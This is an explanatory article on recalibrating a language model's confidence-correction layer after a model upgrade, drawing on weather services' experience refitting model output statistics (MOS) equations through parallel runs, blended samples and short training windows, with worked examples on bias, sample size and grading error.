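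One number that did carry over is the rate of 0.0098 degrees per metre, which the system uses to adjust the temperature for the difference in height between a grid point and a station. The forecast for a station 100 metres below its grid point therefore rises by about 1 degree. The rate comes from the physics of air and, like a perfect prognosis equation, doesn't depend on which model made the forecast.

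An operator who upgrades a language model can similarly keep the code, the type of map and the fitting procedure, but still needs new graded answers to fit new coefficients.

### What a general correction gives up

In an earlier example, the old model was right 70% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, and the new model was right 88% of the time. Suppose engineers had pooled the old model's graded answers with an equal number from another model, which was right 80% of the time at the same confidence. A correction layer fitted to the pooled answers would convert 90% to 75%.

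| Answers with a stated 90% | Error of a layer fitted on the old model (70%) | Error of the pooled layer (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 70% right | 0 points | 5 points too high |
| New model, 88% right | 18 points too low | 13 points too low |

After the upgrade, the pooled layer is less wrong than a specialised layer, but it leaves users of the old model with an error that a specialised layer would have removed. It gives both models the same output for the same signal, so it cannot be exact for both when the two need different corrections. A correction that ignores a model's particular errors is robust when those errors change, but it cannot repair them.

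More inputs can reduce this trade-off. A judge that reads the answers can give two models different confidence when their answers differ, if it can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The other option is to add a small model-specific correction to the general one, as the Canadian researchers did when they tuned their wind equations and Xiao and colleagues did for a new dataset. The general correction can then stay after an upgrade, but the operator must refit the specific one.

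## Testing the old correction on the new model before the switch

An operator can test whether an old correction still works by applying it to the new model before users see that model's answers. Weather services do this in a *parallel run*. The new model forecasts the same dates and places as the operational one, and the existing MOS equations correct both sets of forecasts. The service compares both sets with the same observations, so any difference between their errors comes from the change of model.

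According to Grumm, a 1991 paper by Mary Erickson and others showed that the American weather service needed such tests when it upgraded its regional model. The tests need more than one overall score. In NOAA's *2007 Parallel GFS MOS Evaluation*, the service scored temperatures by mean absolute error (the average size of the error, ignoring sign) and bias (the average of forecast minus observation), and rain probabilities by Brier score. It reported separate results for the warm and cool seasons, and for the contiguous states, Alaska, and Hawaii with Puerto Rico.

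### The American upgrade of spring 2001

*The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, by Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll of the Meteorological Development Laboratory (MDL), describes a parallel run that exposed a fault in the new weather model itself. MDL develops MOS for the National Weather Service, which in May 2000 had introduced new MOS equations based on its global model for more than 1,000 sites. Because MDL expected the model to change, it stored the model's output on a standard grid so that a later increase in resolution would matter less, smoothed the predictors, and added each station's climatological frequencies. But it kept the model's temperature 2 metres above the ground as a predictor, despite its sensitivity to model changes.

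A year later, the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), which run the model, planned to change how the model handled clouds, convection and hurricanes. From March 2001 they ran the new version alongside the operational one. MDL applied its existing equations to both versions and compared the corrected forecasts at about 330 stations, one to eight days ahead.

In the March test, the corrected maximum and minimum temperatures were about 2°F cooler than the operational ones at most ranges, and less accurate. The forecasts of rain probability and cloud cover did not get worse, so the problem seemed to lie in the model's temperatures near the ground. MDL told the modellers, who found an error in the code for snow albedo, the share of sunlight that snow reflects, and corrected it on 14 April.

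The March results no longer applied to the version that would go into service, so NCEP reran the repaired model for February to include a winter month. MDL also tested it from 14 April to 15 May. The accuracy figures for the first 14 days of that test come from MDL's *Impact of May 15, 2001 changes to the AVN/MRF model* (2001).

| Test period | Snow error | Bias of corrected temperatures | Accuracy of corrected temperatures |
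|---|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | Present | About 2°F cooler | Worse |
| February 2001, rerun | Fixed | From 1°F too warm to 0.5°F too cool | Slightly better overall, worse in Alaska beyond five days |
| 14 April to 15 May 2001 | Fixed | Cooler | Daytime maxima worse by up to 0.5°F, night-time minima about the same |

The repaired model was still cooler than the old one. This reduced the bias in February, when the operational forecasts were too warm, but added to an existing cold bias in spring. MDL warned that its samples were small and declined to predict whether MOS as a whole would become more or less accurate.

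The new version still went into operation on 16 May. It forecast the summer hemisphere's circulation better and no longer produced false alarms of tropical storms, and the service judged that these improvements outweighed a cool bias in temperature. The test of the correction was one input to the decision. Its most useful result was finding the snow error, which MDL had not been looking for.

### Which equations coped best

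After the switch, Erickson and colleagues tested whether other equations would have worked better with the new model. They fitted two alternative sets and applied both, as well as the operational set, to the new model's forecasts for 14 April to 15 May.

| Equations | Training data | Accuracy on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Every fifth day of 1992–1996, then 1997–1999 | Best |
| Longer test sample | 1997–2000 | Almost as good |
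| Shorter test sample | 1999–2000 | Worst |

None of the three samples produced equations as accurate on the old model as the operational ones. The shortest sample, from 1999–2000, was also the most uniform, because the last major model changes were in 1998. Kalnay's advice to train on an unchanging model would favour that sample, but it assumes that the equations will correct the same model they were trained on. Here none of the samples contained output from the new version. Erickson and colleagues blame the poor performance of the 1999–2000 sample on both its length and its difference from the new model, and their experiment does not separate the two. Wang and colleagues found that training on several versions of Marin 8B improved transfer to later ones, which also suggests that a uniform sample may be a disadvantage when the model is about to change.

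Their next experiment tried to remove the cold bias from the equations' inputs. The new version began each forecast with almost the same temperatures as the old one, became cooler within 24 hours, and stayed cooler. Yesterday's forecast for today, compared with the temperature from which today's forecast starts, therefore gives an estimate of the bias:

T corrected = T forecast − (T previous − T initial)

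Suppose yesterday's 24-hour forecast for a grid point was 57°F, and today's forecast starts from 60°F at that point. The estimated bias is 57 − 60 = −3°F. If today's forecast for three days ahead is 65°F, the corrected value is 65 − (−3) = 68°F.

One day is a noisy basis for an estimate. Let b be the model's constant bias, and let e₇₂ and e₂₄ be the random errors of today's 72-hour forecast and yesterday's 24-hour forecast. Taking the starting temperature as exact, the error after correction is

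(b + e₇₂) − (b + e₂₄) = e₇₂ − e₂₄

The correction removes the bias but adds yesterday's random error. If the two random errors are independent, the mean squared error changes from b² + Var(e₇₂) to Var(e₂₄) + Var(e₇₂), so the correction helps when b² is greater than Var(e₂₄). With a bias of 3°F and a typical random error of 2°F, it replaces a squared bias of 9 with a variance of 4. But if yesterday's forecast also mistimed a warm front and was 7°F too cold in total, the formula adds 7°F instead of 3°F and makes a forecast whose only error is the bias 4°F too warm.

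Erickson and colleagues applied the formula to the model's temperatures at four heights and fitted new equations to the 1997–2000 forecasts, using the same correction on the inputs. They had to remove the uncorrected temperatures from the candidate predictors because these correlated more strongly than the corrected ones with observed temperatures in the old record. They also had to leave out the 2-metre temperature, one of the best predictors, because the archive of the parallel run lacked its starting values.

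Even so, on the spring test period the new equations forecast daytime maxima more accurately than the operational equations did on the new model. They also did better than a control set fitted to the same years without the correction. They reduced the cold bias by about 1.5°F at all but the shortest range. The benefit shrank at long range, where random errors are larger and a 24-hour bias may no longer apply. The equations remained accurate and nearly unbiased from 16 May to the end of August. This matters more than the spring result because the researchers had not seen the later data when they designed the method.

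Meanwhile, MDL was testing a correction to the finished temperature forecasts, which it re-estimated each month from the previous 30 days. Erickson and colleagues expected this to be harder for rain and other events that may occur only a few times a month. *The Characteristics of GFS MOS Temperature Forecast Guidance Errors*, which covers a decade of frequent model updates, supports the general approach. Most of the errors left after MOS came from the model, and simple bias corrections could remove a large part of them.

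### What a short parallel run can miss

Some model changes barely affect the correction. From 13 December 2001 to 15 March 2002, MDL tested a change in the global model's resolution. The old equations gave nearly identical temperature errors and Brier scores for rain on both versions of the model, so MDL told forecasters to expect little or no difference.

NCEP's *Global Forecast System (GFS) Upgrade Implemented July 28, 2010* (2010) describes a larger upgrade, which refined the grid from about 35 to 27 kilometres and brought new schemes for radiation, clouds and the air near the ground. MDL's *Parallel Evaluation of GFS MOS* (2010) reports a test in which the laboratory applied the operational equations to the new model for 30 days, from 14 June to 14 July. The laboratory checked temperature, dew point and the probability of thunderstorms. For thunderstorms it used Brier scores and reliability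 diagrams, which plot observed frequency against forecast probability. In May 2011 NCEP changed the model again to address several problems with the 2010 version, including an increased warm bias near the ground over land.

A thirty-day test in summer does not show how the correction will perform in winter, and the reverse also holds. EMC's *Global Forecast System* (2012), a log of model changes kept by NCEP's modelling centre, records that in June 2012 users reported late-afternoon forecasts that were too cold and too wet for the drought-stricken central United States, both in the model and in MOS. The modellers traced the errors to a table that let plants draw too much water from deep soil. Fixing it clearly improved the summer forecasts but hardly changed those for January and February, when the sun is too weak for the fault to matter. A parallel run in winter would therefore have missed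 the fault.

### The same test for a language model

For a language model, the test uses graded questions instead of weather stations. The operator gives the old and new models the same questions with its production prompts and settings, grades both sets of answers by the same procedure, and then applies the old correction layer to both models' raw confidence. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of test cases whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or underlying documents change. A confidence layer needs retesting after the same changes, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the prompt format alone can shift the raw confidence signal.

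The operator scores each model's raw and corrected confidence by Brier score, ECE and AUROC. They also refit the correction layer on some of the new model's answers and score it on the rest.

| Comparison | What the operator learns |
|---|---|
| New model, corrected against raw | Whether the old layer still helps |
| Corrected, new model against old | Whether users will get worse probabilities than before |
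| New model, old layer against refitted layer | How much a refit would gain |
| Raw AUROC, new model against old | Whether the signal still ranks answers |

The first comparison helps prevent the error in the earlier 90% example, where the corrected Brier score improved after the upgrade even though the correction layer had become harmful.

Someone has to grade the new model's answers, because neither the old grades nor the new model's confidence can replace new grades. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether the new model's confidence could identify the answers that an update had made worse. On one set of mathematics problems, confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.63 over all questions.

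The grading rule can make a correction layer appear to fail. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. On a test of following instructions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking tolerated small differences in format. Strict marking could make the layer look overconfident because of stray formatting. But if the operator's software rejects badly formatted answers, those failures are real and strict marking is the right choice.

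### Results by subject, difficulty and confidence band

Xu and Wu also found that accuracy can change by very different amounts on easy and hard questions. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, accuracy on graduate-level questions rose by 3.8 points on average, but by 8.4 points on the easy ones and 0.1 on the hard ones, and Sol did reliably worse on 4.8% of all the questions. They measured accuracy and not confidence, but the old correction layer will be wrong by different amounts at different difficulties unless the model's confidence changes by the same amounts as its accuracy.

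Opposite shifts can almost cancel in an average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied language models that score research proposals. On average, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

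The same can happen to a correction layer. Suppose that the layer outputs 80% for 1,000 of each model's answers, on the same questions:

| Subject | Answers | Old model, right | New model, right | Layer's error on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 400 | 79% | 87% | 7 points too low |
| Science | 400 | 79% | 85% | 5 points too low |
| Law | 200 | 79% | 46% | 34 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 79% | 78% | 2 points too high |

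The overall ECE rises only from 0.01 to 0.02 and the overall Brier score only from 0.166 to 0.172, but the Brier score in law is 0.364. Computing the ECE within each subject and averaging by subject size gives 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.116, which reveals the failure. Refitting one curve to all the answers would lower 80% confidence to 78% and leave confidence in the law answers 32 points too high, so the new layer needs the subject as an input.

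An operator therefore needs results for each confidence band within each subject, where there are enough answers. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures calibration this way, with ten confidence bands per topic.

Failures can also be confined to one model. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested a predictor that estimates partway through a programming task whether an AI agent will succeed or fail. Cao applied it, with its calibration map unchanged, to agents it wasn't trained on. Between pairs of these agents, the calibration error typically differed by 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure. But predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were off by about 14 points, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11, however Cao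 resampled or divided the tasks. So even if a correction worked on earlier upgrades, the next one still needs its own test.

Wang and colleagues' knowledge contrast set, the questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly, makes a useful extra group. Raw calibration scores mislead there, because half of the pooled answers are right by construction. If the versions give their answers confidences p₁ and p₂, Wang and colleagues rescale the first to

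p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

If the two versions have confidences of 80% and 60%, the first gets 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, and the second gets 27%. The formula assumes that the versions' successes are independent given the two confidences.

### How many questions are enough

With 200 law answers, of which 46% are right, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so a 34-point gap between confidence and accuracy is far too large to be explained by sampling error. With 20 answers, the margin would be about 22 points. An operator needs about 140 answers given 80% confidence to have an 80% chance of detecting that such answers are really right only 70% of the time.

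ECE is especially unreliable in small groups because it counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive. If a perfectly calibrated layer assigns 80% confidence to each of 20 answers, its ECE will average about 0.07 from chance alone. The signed gap will average zero, so it is the safer measure.

The usual way to put a margin on a score is the *bootstrap*. The operator draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the two models' scores. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Each drawn question has to bring both models' answers with it, because

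Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If each model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.6, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference over 1,000 questions from 0.011 to 0.007. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this paired comparison, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to more than two models.

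Questions about the same passage, or repeated answers to one question, are not independent evidence. If each passage has 20 questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is √(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 1.7 times the one calculated as if the errors were independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related questions to account for this.

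Repeated answers help detect changes on individual questions. Xu and Wu found 457 such changes that were reliable across their comparisons, and they could not have established any of them from a single answer per model. A test of the correction layer measures results across groups of questions, so for a fixed number of answers, new questions are usually more useful than repeats. Xu and Wu's sample had only four questions on military science, too few to represent the subject however often they were repeated. Accuracy on those four fell by 27.5 points with GPT-5.5 and then rose by 16 with Sol.

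Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, 40 groups tested at the 5% level will give two on average. To see how many changes would appear by chance, Xu and Wu shuffle the version labels at random and rerun the whole analysis. An operator can do the same by swapping the two models' records on randomly chosen questions, keeping each confidence paired with its mark.

### Deciding what to do

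The results lead to one of four decisions, and an operator may need different ones for different subjects.

| Decision | Test result | Weather counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the layer | The old layer improves on the new model's raw confidence, with no serious loss in any important group | The resolution change of 2001–02 |
| Refit it | The signal still ranks answers, but the corrected probabilities are wrong overall or in some groups | The equations with corrected inputs, tested in 2001 |
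| Fall back to raw confidence | Raw confidence beats the old layer, and there are too few graded answers for a refit | Rarely sensible, because raw forecasts have large local errors |
| Delay the switch | The signal has stopped ranking answers, a critical group fails with no quick repair, or the pattern suggests a fault in the new model | The snow error of March 2001 |

In the law example, the operator would refit the layer with the subject as an input. Until then, the operator would show no confidence for law answers unless the raw figure proves better.

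The order of the checks matters, because refitting the correction is pointless if the new model's scores no longer carry a signal. For models that score proposals, Zhang and Yang use about 200 test calls to check first whether the scores have collapsed toward a single value, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does when one version scores the same proposals twice, and finally whether a shift in the average needs correcting. Mistral Small 3.2 failed the first check because it gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals.

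Zhang and Yang's small test was better at identifying the kind of change than its size. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold for 12.5% of the 48 test proposals, but for 33% of a larger sample. Zhang and Yang advise a larger test whenever a result is close to a limit. The operator should set those limits before seeing the results, for example that no subject with at least 150 answers may be off by more than 10 points.

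Delaying the switch means going without the new model's improvements. According to *TPB 464*, a technical bulletin of the National Weather Service, the service froze its regional forecasting system after August 1991 so that the MOS developers could work with a fixed model. This protected the correction but stopped further improvements to the system. Customers of a commercial language model can't freeze it in this way, because vendors retire old versions on a published schedule. They can delay the switch only until the retirement date, and that time is best spent grading the new model's answers.

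## Refitting when the new model has few graded cases

An operator who refits the correction layer usually has thousands of graded answers from the old model and a few dozen from the new one. Those few dozen give only a rough estimate of how often the new model is right, and the old answers may not reflect its accuracy. Weather services face the same shortage whenever they change a numerical model.

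In the earlier example, the old model was right 70% of the time when it stated 90%, and the new model is right 88% of the time. Suppose the operator blends the two observed success rates, giving the old one a weight w and the new one a weight 1 − w. If the old sample is large enough for its sampling error not to matter, the expected squared error of the blend is

w²d² + (1 − w)²v, with v = p(1 − p)/n

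Here d is the difference between the two models' true success rates, p is the new model's true rate, and n is the number of new graded answers. The term with d is the error from using the wrong model, and the term with v is the error from using a small sample. Their sum is smallest when

w = v / (v + d²)

With 35 new answers, v is 0.0030, so the old answers should get a weight of about 9%. If the old model had been right 84% of the time instead of 70%, the weight should be about 65%. The operator doesn't know the gap d and can estimate it only from the new answers. The standard error on 35 answers is about 5.5 points, so a gap of 18 points would be obvious. A gap of 4 points could go unnoticed, but using the old answers would then do little harm.

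### The replacement of the Eta model in 2006

On 20 June 2006, NCEP replaced the Eta model, its regional model for North America, with the Nonhydrostatic Mesoscale Model (NMM). Antolik and Baker describe how MDL dealt with the change in *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples*. In a parallel run from March to May, MDL had applied the existing MOS equations to the new model at 335 stations. The average temperature error rose by as much as 0.5°F, a loss of accuracy of up to 25% at the shortest ranges. The Brier score for rain probability worsened by at most about 5%, and only at the longer ranges.

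Antolik and Baker attribute much of the difference to how MDL fits the equations. Each station has its own temperature equation, which is tuned to the model's errors at that station. For rain, MDL pools similar stations, as the German service does, so the equation is less closely tuned to any of them. Temperature equations also rely more on predictors from the lowest levels of the model, which upgrades change most often. This explanation fits dew point less well. The dew point equations used the same predictors as the temperature equations, but their error rose less and their bias even shrank. Antolik and Baker could not tell whether the new model handled moisture better or the test months happened to suit the old equations.

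As a stopgap, NCEP kept a version of the Eta model running twice a day solely to feed its MOS equations. This used computing time that other models needed. NCEP also did not distribute the Eta output, so forecasters could not see the forecasts the guidance was based on. A language model's operator could similarly keep the old model running and show its corrected confidence with the new model's answers, but when the two models disagree, that confidence would describe the old model's answer, which the user never sees.

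In MDL's experience, robust equations need at least two six-month seasons of output from a stable model. MDL did not have that much when it began work on a replacement in mid-2007, because NCEP had made extensive changes to the NMM on 19 December 2006, in the middle of its first winter in service. MDL therefore tested samples that mixed the two models.

At 49 stations, equations fitted to half a winter of NMM output did better when Eta output from the year before was added to the sample. Adding a winter of Eta output to a full winter of NMM output also reduced the error, though the old Eta equations had a smaller temperature bias in that test. MDL then built a complete prototype on the mixed sample, with an extra predictor that adjusts temperature for elevation. On NMM output, the prototype was clearly more accurate than the old equations, and about as accurate as they had been on Eta output.

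These tests covered only a few weeks of weather. Antolik and Baker later compared the prototype with equations fitted to NMM output alone, using data from the whole winter of 2007–08, which had not been used to fit either set. The temperature errors were within 0.2°F of each other, and those from the mixed sample were slightly smaller. The old data had therefore helped most when the new data covered only half a season. This is consistent with Erickson and colleagues' 2001 tests, in which the shortest sample gave the worst results.

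A longer sample includes more kinds of weather, which makes the equations more stable, but part of it has the wrong statistical properties. Antolik and Baker conclude that the benefit outweighs the harm as long as the model versions are "substantively similar". They would not expect combining data from the NMM and the American global model to work, because the two designs differ markedly. The new equations went into operation in December 2008, two and a half years after the switch.

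### Canada's updateable MOS

The Canadian service had given up MOS by 1989 because its models changed too often. It returned to the method in September 2000 with *updateable MOS* (UMOS), which refits the equations automatically and phases in each new model. Vallée and Wilson describe its main parts in *Updateable Model Output Statistics*.

The system relies on the fact that a linear regression does not need the individual cases. With one predictor x and an observed value y, the coefficients depend only on the number of cases N and four sums:

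c₁ = (NΣxy − ΣxΣy) / (NΣx² − (Σx)²), c₀ = (Σy − c₁Σx) / N

With several predictors, the system stores a matrix of such sums and cross-products. To blend two models, it multiplies each model's sums by a weight, adds them, and solves for the coefficients as usual. It works as follows:

1. Each day, the system adds the latest forecasts and observations to the stored sums. Every station, season, forecast range and forecast quantity has its own set.
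2. When the weather model changes, the system starts a new set of sums and keeps the old one.
3. Once the new set has 30 cases (35 for rain probability), the system blends it with the old set. Each new case has a weight of up to 1.6, and the weights of the old cases bring the total to the equivalent of 300 cases.
4. About once a week, the system selects the predictors again and recalculates the coefficients.
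5. When the new set reaches 300 cases (325 for wind and 350 for rain probability), the old model's data no longer count.

Gagnon and Casati (2016), in *Post-Processing at the Meteorological Service of Canada*, estimate that collecting 300 cases takes about two years, because summer and winter have separate equations. If the model changes more often than that, the equations are always fitted partly to data from an earlier version.

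For example, suppose that a station has 488 cases from an old model whose forecasts were 2 degrees too warm on average. It also has 35 cases from a new model whose forecasts are 0.5 degrees too warm. At a weight of 1.6, the 35 new cases count as 56. The old cases have to supply the other 244, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If the equation does nothing but remove the bias, it subtracts

(244 × 2 + 56 × 0.5) / 300 = 1.72 degrees

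The blend should subtract only 0.5 degrees but subtracts about 1.7, so the corrected forecasts are about 1.2 degrees too cold. They would be 1.4 degrees too cold if all 523 cases were pooled with equal weight, and 1.5 degrees too cold with the old equation. After 100 new cases at the same weight, the blend's error would fall to 0.7 degrees. The blend adapts faster than simple pooling, but it still overcorrects for months if the upgrade removed most of the bias.

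#### The first switch

On 11 September 2001, the Canadian service gave its regional model a new scheme for calculating exchanges of heat and moisture at the land surface. A six-week parallel run had produced about 35 cases per station from the new version, compared with several hundred from the old version over nearly three years. As far as the system's developers knew, this was the first time a Canadian model had entered service with MOS equations fitted partly to its own output.

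The developers checked the forecasts at about 220 stations over the next three weeks. The raw temperatures were too cold, and so were those from the older perfect prognosis equations, which pass on the model's bias. The UMOS temperatures were slightly too warm. The UMOS equations had overcorrected, as in the example, because most of their data still came from the old model, which had larger biases.

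UMOS nevertheless explained 2 to 3 percentage points more of the variation in temperature than perfect prognosis did. For rain probability, it had a small advantage up to 18 hours ahead and almost none after that. For wind speed 18 hours ahead, its forecasts were in the right category 53% of the time, compared with 36% for perfect prognosis and 39% for the raw model. The wind comparison is not exact, because the UMOS forecasts were for the highest speed over three hours and the others for the speed at a single time.

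These results do not separate the effect of the new data from the other advantages of MOS. Vallée and Wilson tested that effect between January and April 2002 by running two sets of equations on the new model. They fitted one set only to the old model's data and the other to a blend of old and new data, updated each week. The equations without new data overcorrected the temperature bias more. For cloud amount, which has four categories, the blended equations were right more often at every forecast range, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The blended temperature equations also used the model's own surface temperature as a predictor more often than before, presumably because the new land scheme had made it more accurate. A refit that adjusted only the coefficients of the old predictors could not have made this change.

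An earlier test followed a major model change in September 1998. Wilson and Vallée (2002), in *Progress in the development of the Canadian updateable model output statistics (UMOS)*, report that the coefficients changed remarkably little during the transition and that a fairly small number of new cases was usually enough to produce the change. Only the wind equations fitted slightly worse while data from the two models were mixed, probably because the model's resolution had changed. Stauffer, Vergeiner and Mayr (2011), in *The Austrian updateable model output statistic system (A-UMOS)*, adapted the design to the European Centre's global model and also found that the equations fitted well during transitions.

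The drawback of UMOS is its upkeep. Gagnon and Casati note that it involves a very large number of equations and needs constant monitoring, for example when a station changes. They describe perfect prognosis as virtually maintenance-free, but ask whether it gets too little maintenance, since some of the equations in use in 2016 dated from 1987. According to Wilson and Casati, the UMOS temperature and wind forecasts were still running after 20 years. In 2018, however, the service replaced the UMOS forecasts of categorical variables with smoothed output straight from the model.

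### Short windows and long memories

A simpler way to exclude the old model's data is to fit only on recent days, as Gneiting and colleagues did with a 40-day window. There are no weights to set, and 40 days after a change the window contains nothing from the old model. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) tested in *Remember the past* whether this quick recovery is worth the small sample. They applied non-homogeneous regression to the European Centre's ensemble forecasts of temperature, 12 to 72 hours ahead, at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, with five each on plains, in the Alpine foreland and in the mountains.

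| Scheme | Training data | Fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The last 40 days | New fit every day |
| Regularised window | The last 40 days | One step of the fitting procedure each day, starting from yesterday's coefficients |
| Window plus | The last 40 days, and 81 days around the same date in each of the previous four years | New fit every day |
| Smooth model | Four full years | One fit, with coefficients that vary smoothly over the year |

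On 8 March 2016, the European Centre moved its ensemble to a finer grid, which changed the height of the model's terrain. Lang and colleagues chose this upgrade because they expected it to affect temperature corrections more than most upgrades do. They compared the schemes using only data from before the change, with testing that began immediately after it, and with testing that began later, when the long memories contained data from both versions.

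Overall, the window-plus scheme and the smooth model had a median CRPS about 3% to 5% better than the sliding window's. On the plains and in the foreland, they kept this advantage in all three situations. In the mountains, they lost it when testing began right after the change, but regained it when the training data included both versions. *Revision of ‘npg-2019-49’* (Lang, 2019), a reply to the paper's reviewers, attributes the loss to the training data, which came entirely from the old version for the smooth model and mostly from it for the window-plus scheme.

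The sliding window adapted quickly, but its coefficients varied widely from week to week, and in most places this hurt the forecasts more than outdated data did. Regularisation made the coefficients steadier but hardly improved the forecasts on the plains and made them worse in the mountains. Taking three steps a day instead of one was not generally better. For a language model, the equivalent would be to start from the old layer and adjust it slightly using a few new graded answers. Such a layer can be slow to adapt if it starts far from the right values.

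How far these results carry over depends on the size of the change. The new grid affected the Altdorf station most, changing its height in the model by 47.4 metres, or about half a degree at the Australian system's rate of 0.0098 degrees per metre. A four-year memory would do far more harm after an upgrade like the one from GPT-4o to o3 on law-school puzzles. Lang obtained similar results for daily rainfall, but cautions that other model changes may turn out differently and need their own evaluation.

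### Why grades are scarcer than weather observations

A weather service that runs its old and new models in parallel for six weeks gets about 40 new cases at every station without collecting extra data. The stations report on schedule regardless of the forecast, and the service can check every model it runs against the same reports.

Luo and colleagues point out that grading a language model's answers in mathematics and medical diagnosis requires experts, which makes reliable labels slow and difficult to produce. If the new model answers a question differently, the old grade no longer applies, and a person has to read the new answer unless the operator has an answer key and can rerun the old questions and mark them automatically. Users also send complaints unprompted, but these are a biased sample, since people are more likely to report an answer that has caused them trouble.

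A second language model can do the grading cheaply. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses 1,065 questions that one model wrote and labelled, then labelled again without seeing its first labels. Questions whose two labels differed were dropped, and a different model agreed with 94% to 99% of the remaining labels, depending on the question set. Accuracy then means agreement with the labelling model, and the paper warns that a correction fitted to these labels would not transfer to a deployment that uses a different kind of label.

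A grader's mistakes also do not average out as the sample grows. Suppose that the new model is right 88% of the time and the grader misjudges 5% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. The apparent success rate is

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.842

The layer would settle about 4 points too low even with a million grades. An operator who knew the grader's error rate could reverse the calculation. *BetaConform* estimates the accuracy of a group of language-model judges from a few human annotations. When annotations are scarce, it also uses what it has learned from public datasets. This again combines old data with new, but to assess the grader.

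When grades are scarce, the operator has to choose which questions to grade. *Zuse* (2026), which introduces a family of models for European languages, found that calibration varied far more by task than by language. On shared questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy differed between languages by hardly more than sampling noise would produce, while the ECE ranged from 0.007 on one source of questions to 0.091 on another. The paper concludes that a new task needs its own calibration data, but a new language on a known task needs less. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset. Fifty grades spread over an operator's main tasks are therefore likely to be more useful than fifty from one task in several languages.

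### Fewer parameters for fewer cases

Every coefficient that an operator estimates from a small sample adds some error of its own. For a linear regression with k coefficients fitted to n cases, the expected squared error on new cases is roughly

σ²(1 + k/n)

where σ² is the error that would remain with perfect coefficients. A temperature equation with four predictors and a constant has five coefficients. With 30 cases, the fitting adds about 17% to the squared error, and with 300 cases, about 2%. If the service kept the old slopes and refitted only the constant, 30 cases would add about 3%. That is the better choice as long as the old slopes are still nearly right.

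The equivalent for a correction layer is to keep the old layer and fit a Platt equation on top of it, with the old layer's log-odds as the input:

log-odds of new output = a + b × log-odds of old output

With very few grades, the operator can fix b at 1 and fit only a. Suppose the old layer converts a stated 90% to 70% and a stated 60% to 40%, and the new model's graded answers stated at 90% are right 88% of the time. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85 and those of 88% are 1.99, so a is about 1.15. The same shift raises the corrected value for a stated 60% from 40% to about 68%. This second value is a guess based entirely on the answers stated at 90%, and it is right only if the upgrade changed both levels by the same amount in log-odds. With enough graded answers at both levels, the operator can fit b as well.

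The number of grades can also make the data seem more adequate than they are when the new model is accurate. Hess's rule of thumb is ten recorded events per predictor, and for a good model the rare event is a wrong answer. A model that is right 88% of the time makes only about four mistakes in 35 answers, so collecting ten would take more than 80 answers.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how many graded cases a correction needs. Subramani and colleagues' forests of decision trees did well with only 25 graded tool calls. The forests use hidden states, which contain far more information than a single score, and averaging many trees limits overfitting to a small sample. But they still had to be trained on calls from the model they were scoring, so an upgrade would require grading 25 calls from the new model.

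### Blending old and new graded answers

An operator can apply the Canadian method to a correction layer that sorts answers into confidence bands. The operator only needs to store two sums for each band, the number of answers and the number of correct answers. A logistic map such as Platt scaling cannot be reduced to a few sums, so the operator has to keep each answer's signal and grade, but these records take up little space.

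The Canadian weights depend only on the number of cases, not on how much the model has changed. Suppose we have 488 old answers and 35 new ones, all with a stated confidence of 90%, and use the same weights as in the temperature example. Suppose also that the new model is right 88% of the time. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated success rate, in percentage points.

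| Old model's success rate | Old answers only | Blend with Canadian weights | New answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18.1 | 14.8 | 5.5 |
| 84% | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The blend is better than either sample alone after a small change, but after a large change the old answers lower the estimate to about 73%, and the operator would do much better to discard them. An operator who uses the Canadian design should therefore weight the old answers according to how far the first new grades differ from the old layer's output.

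*BUDDY*, a 2026 method, is more selective about which old cases to use. It assumes a large graded dataset and a small one from the deployment that cover the same task and partly overlap. It first fits an ensemble of calibrators to the large dataset, then fits a separate temperature for each group of questions to correct systematic errors. Finally, it adapts the result to the deployment, giving more weight to cases in the large dataset that resemble the deployment's.

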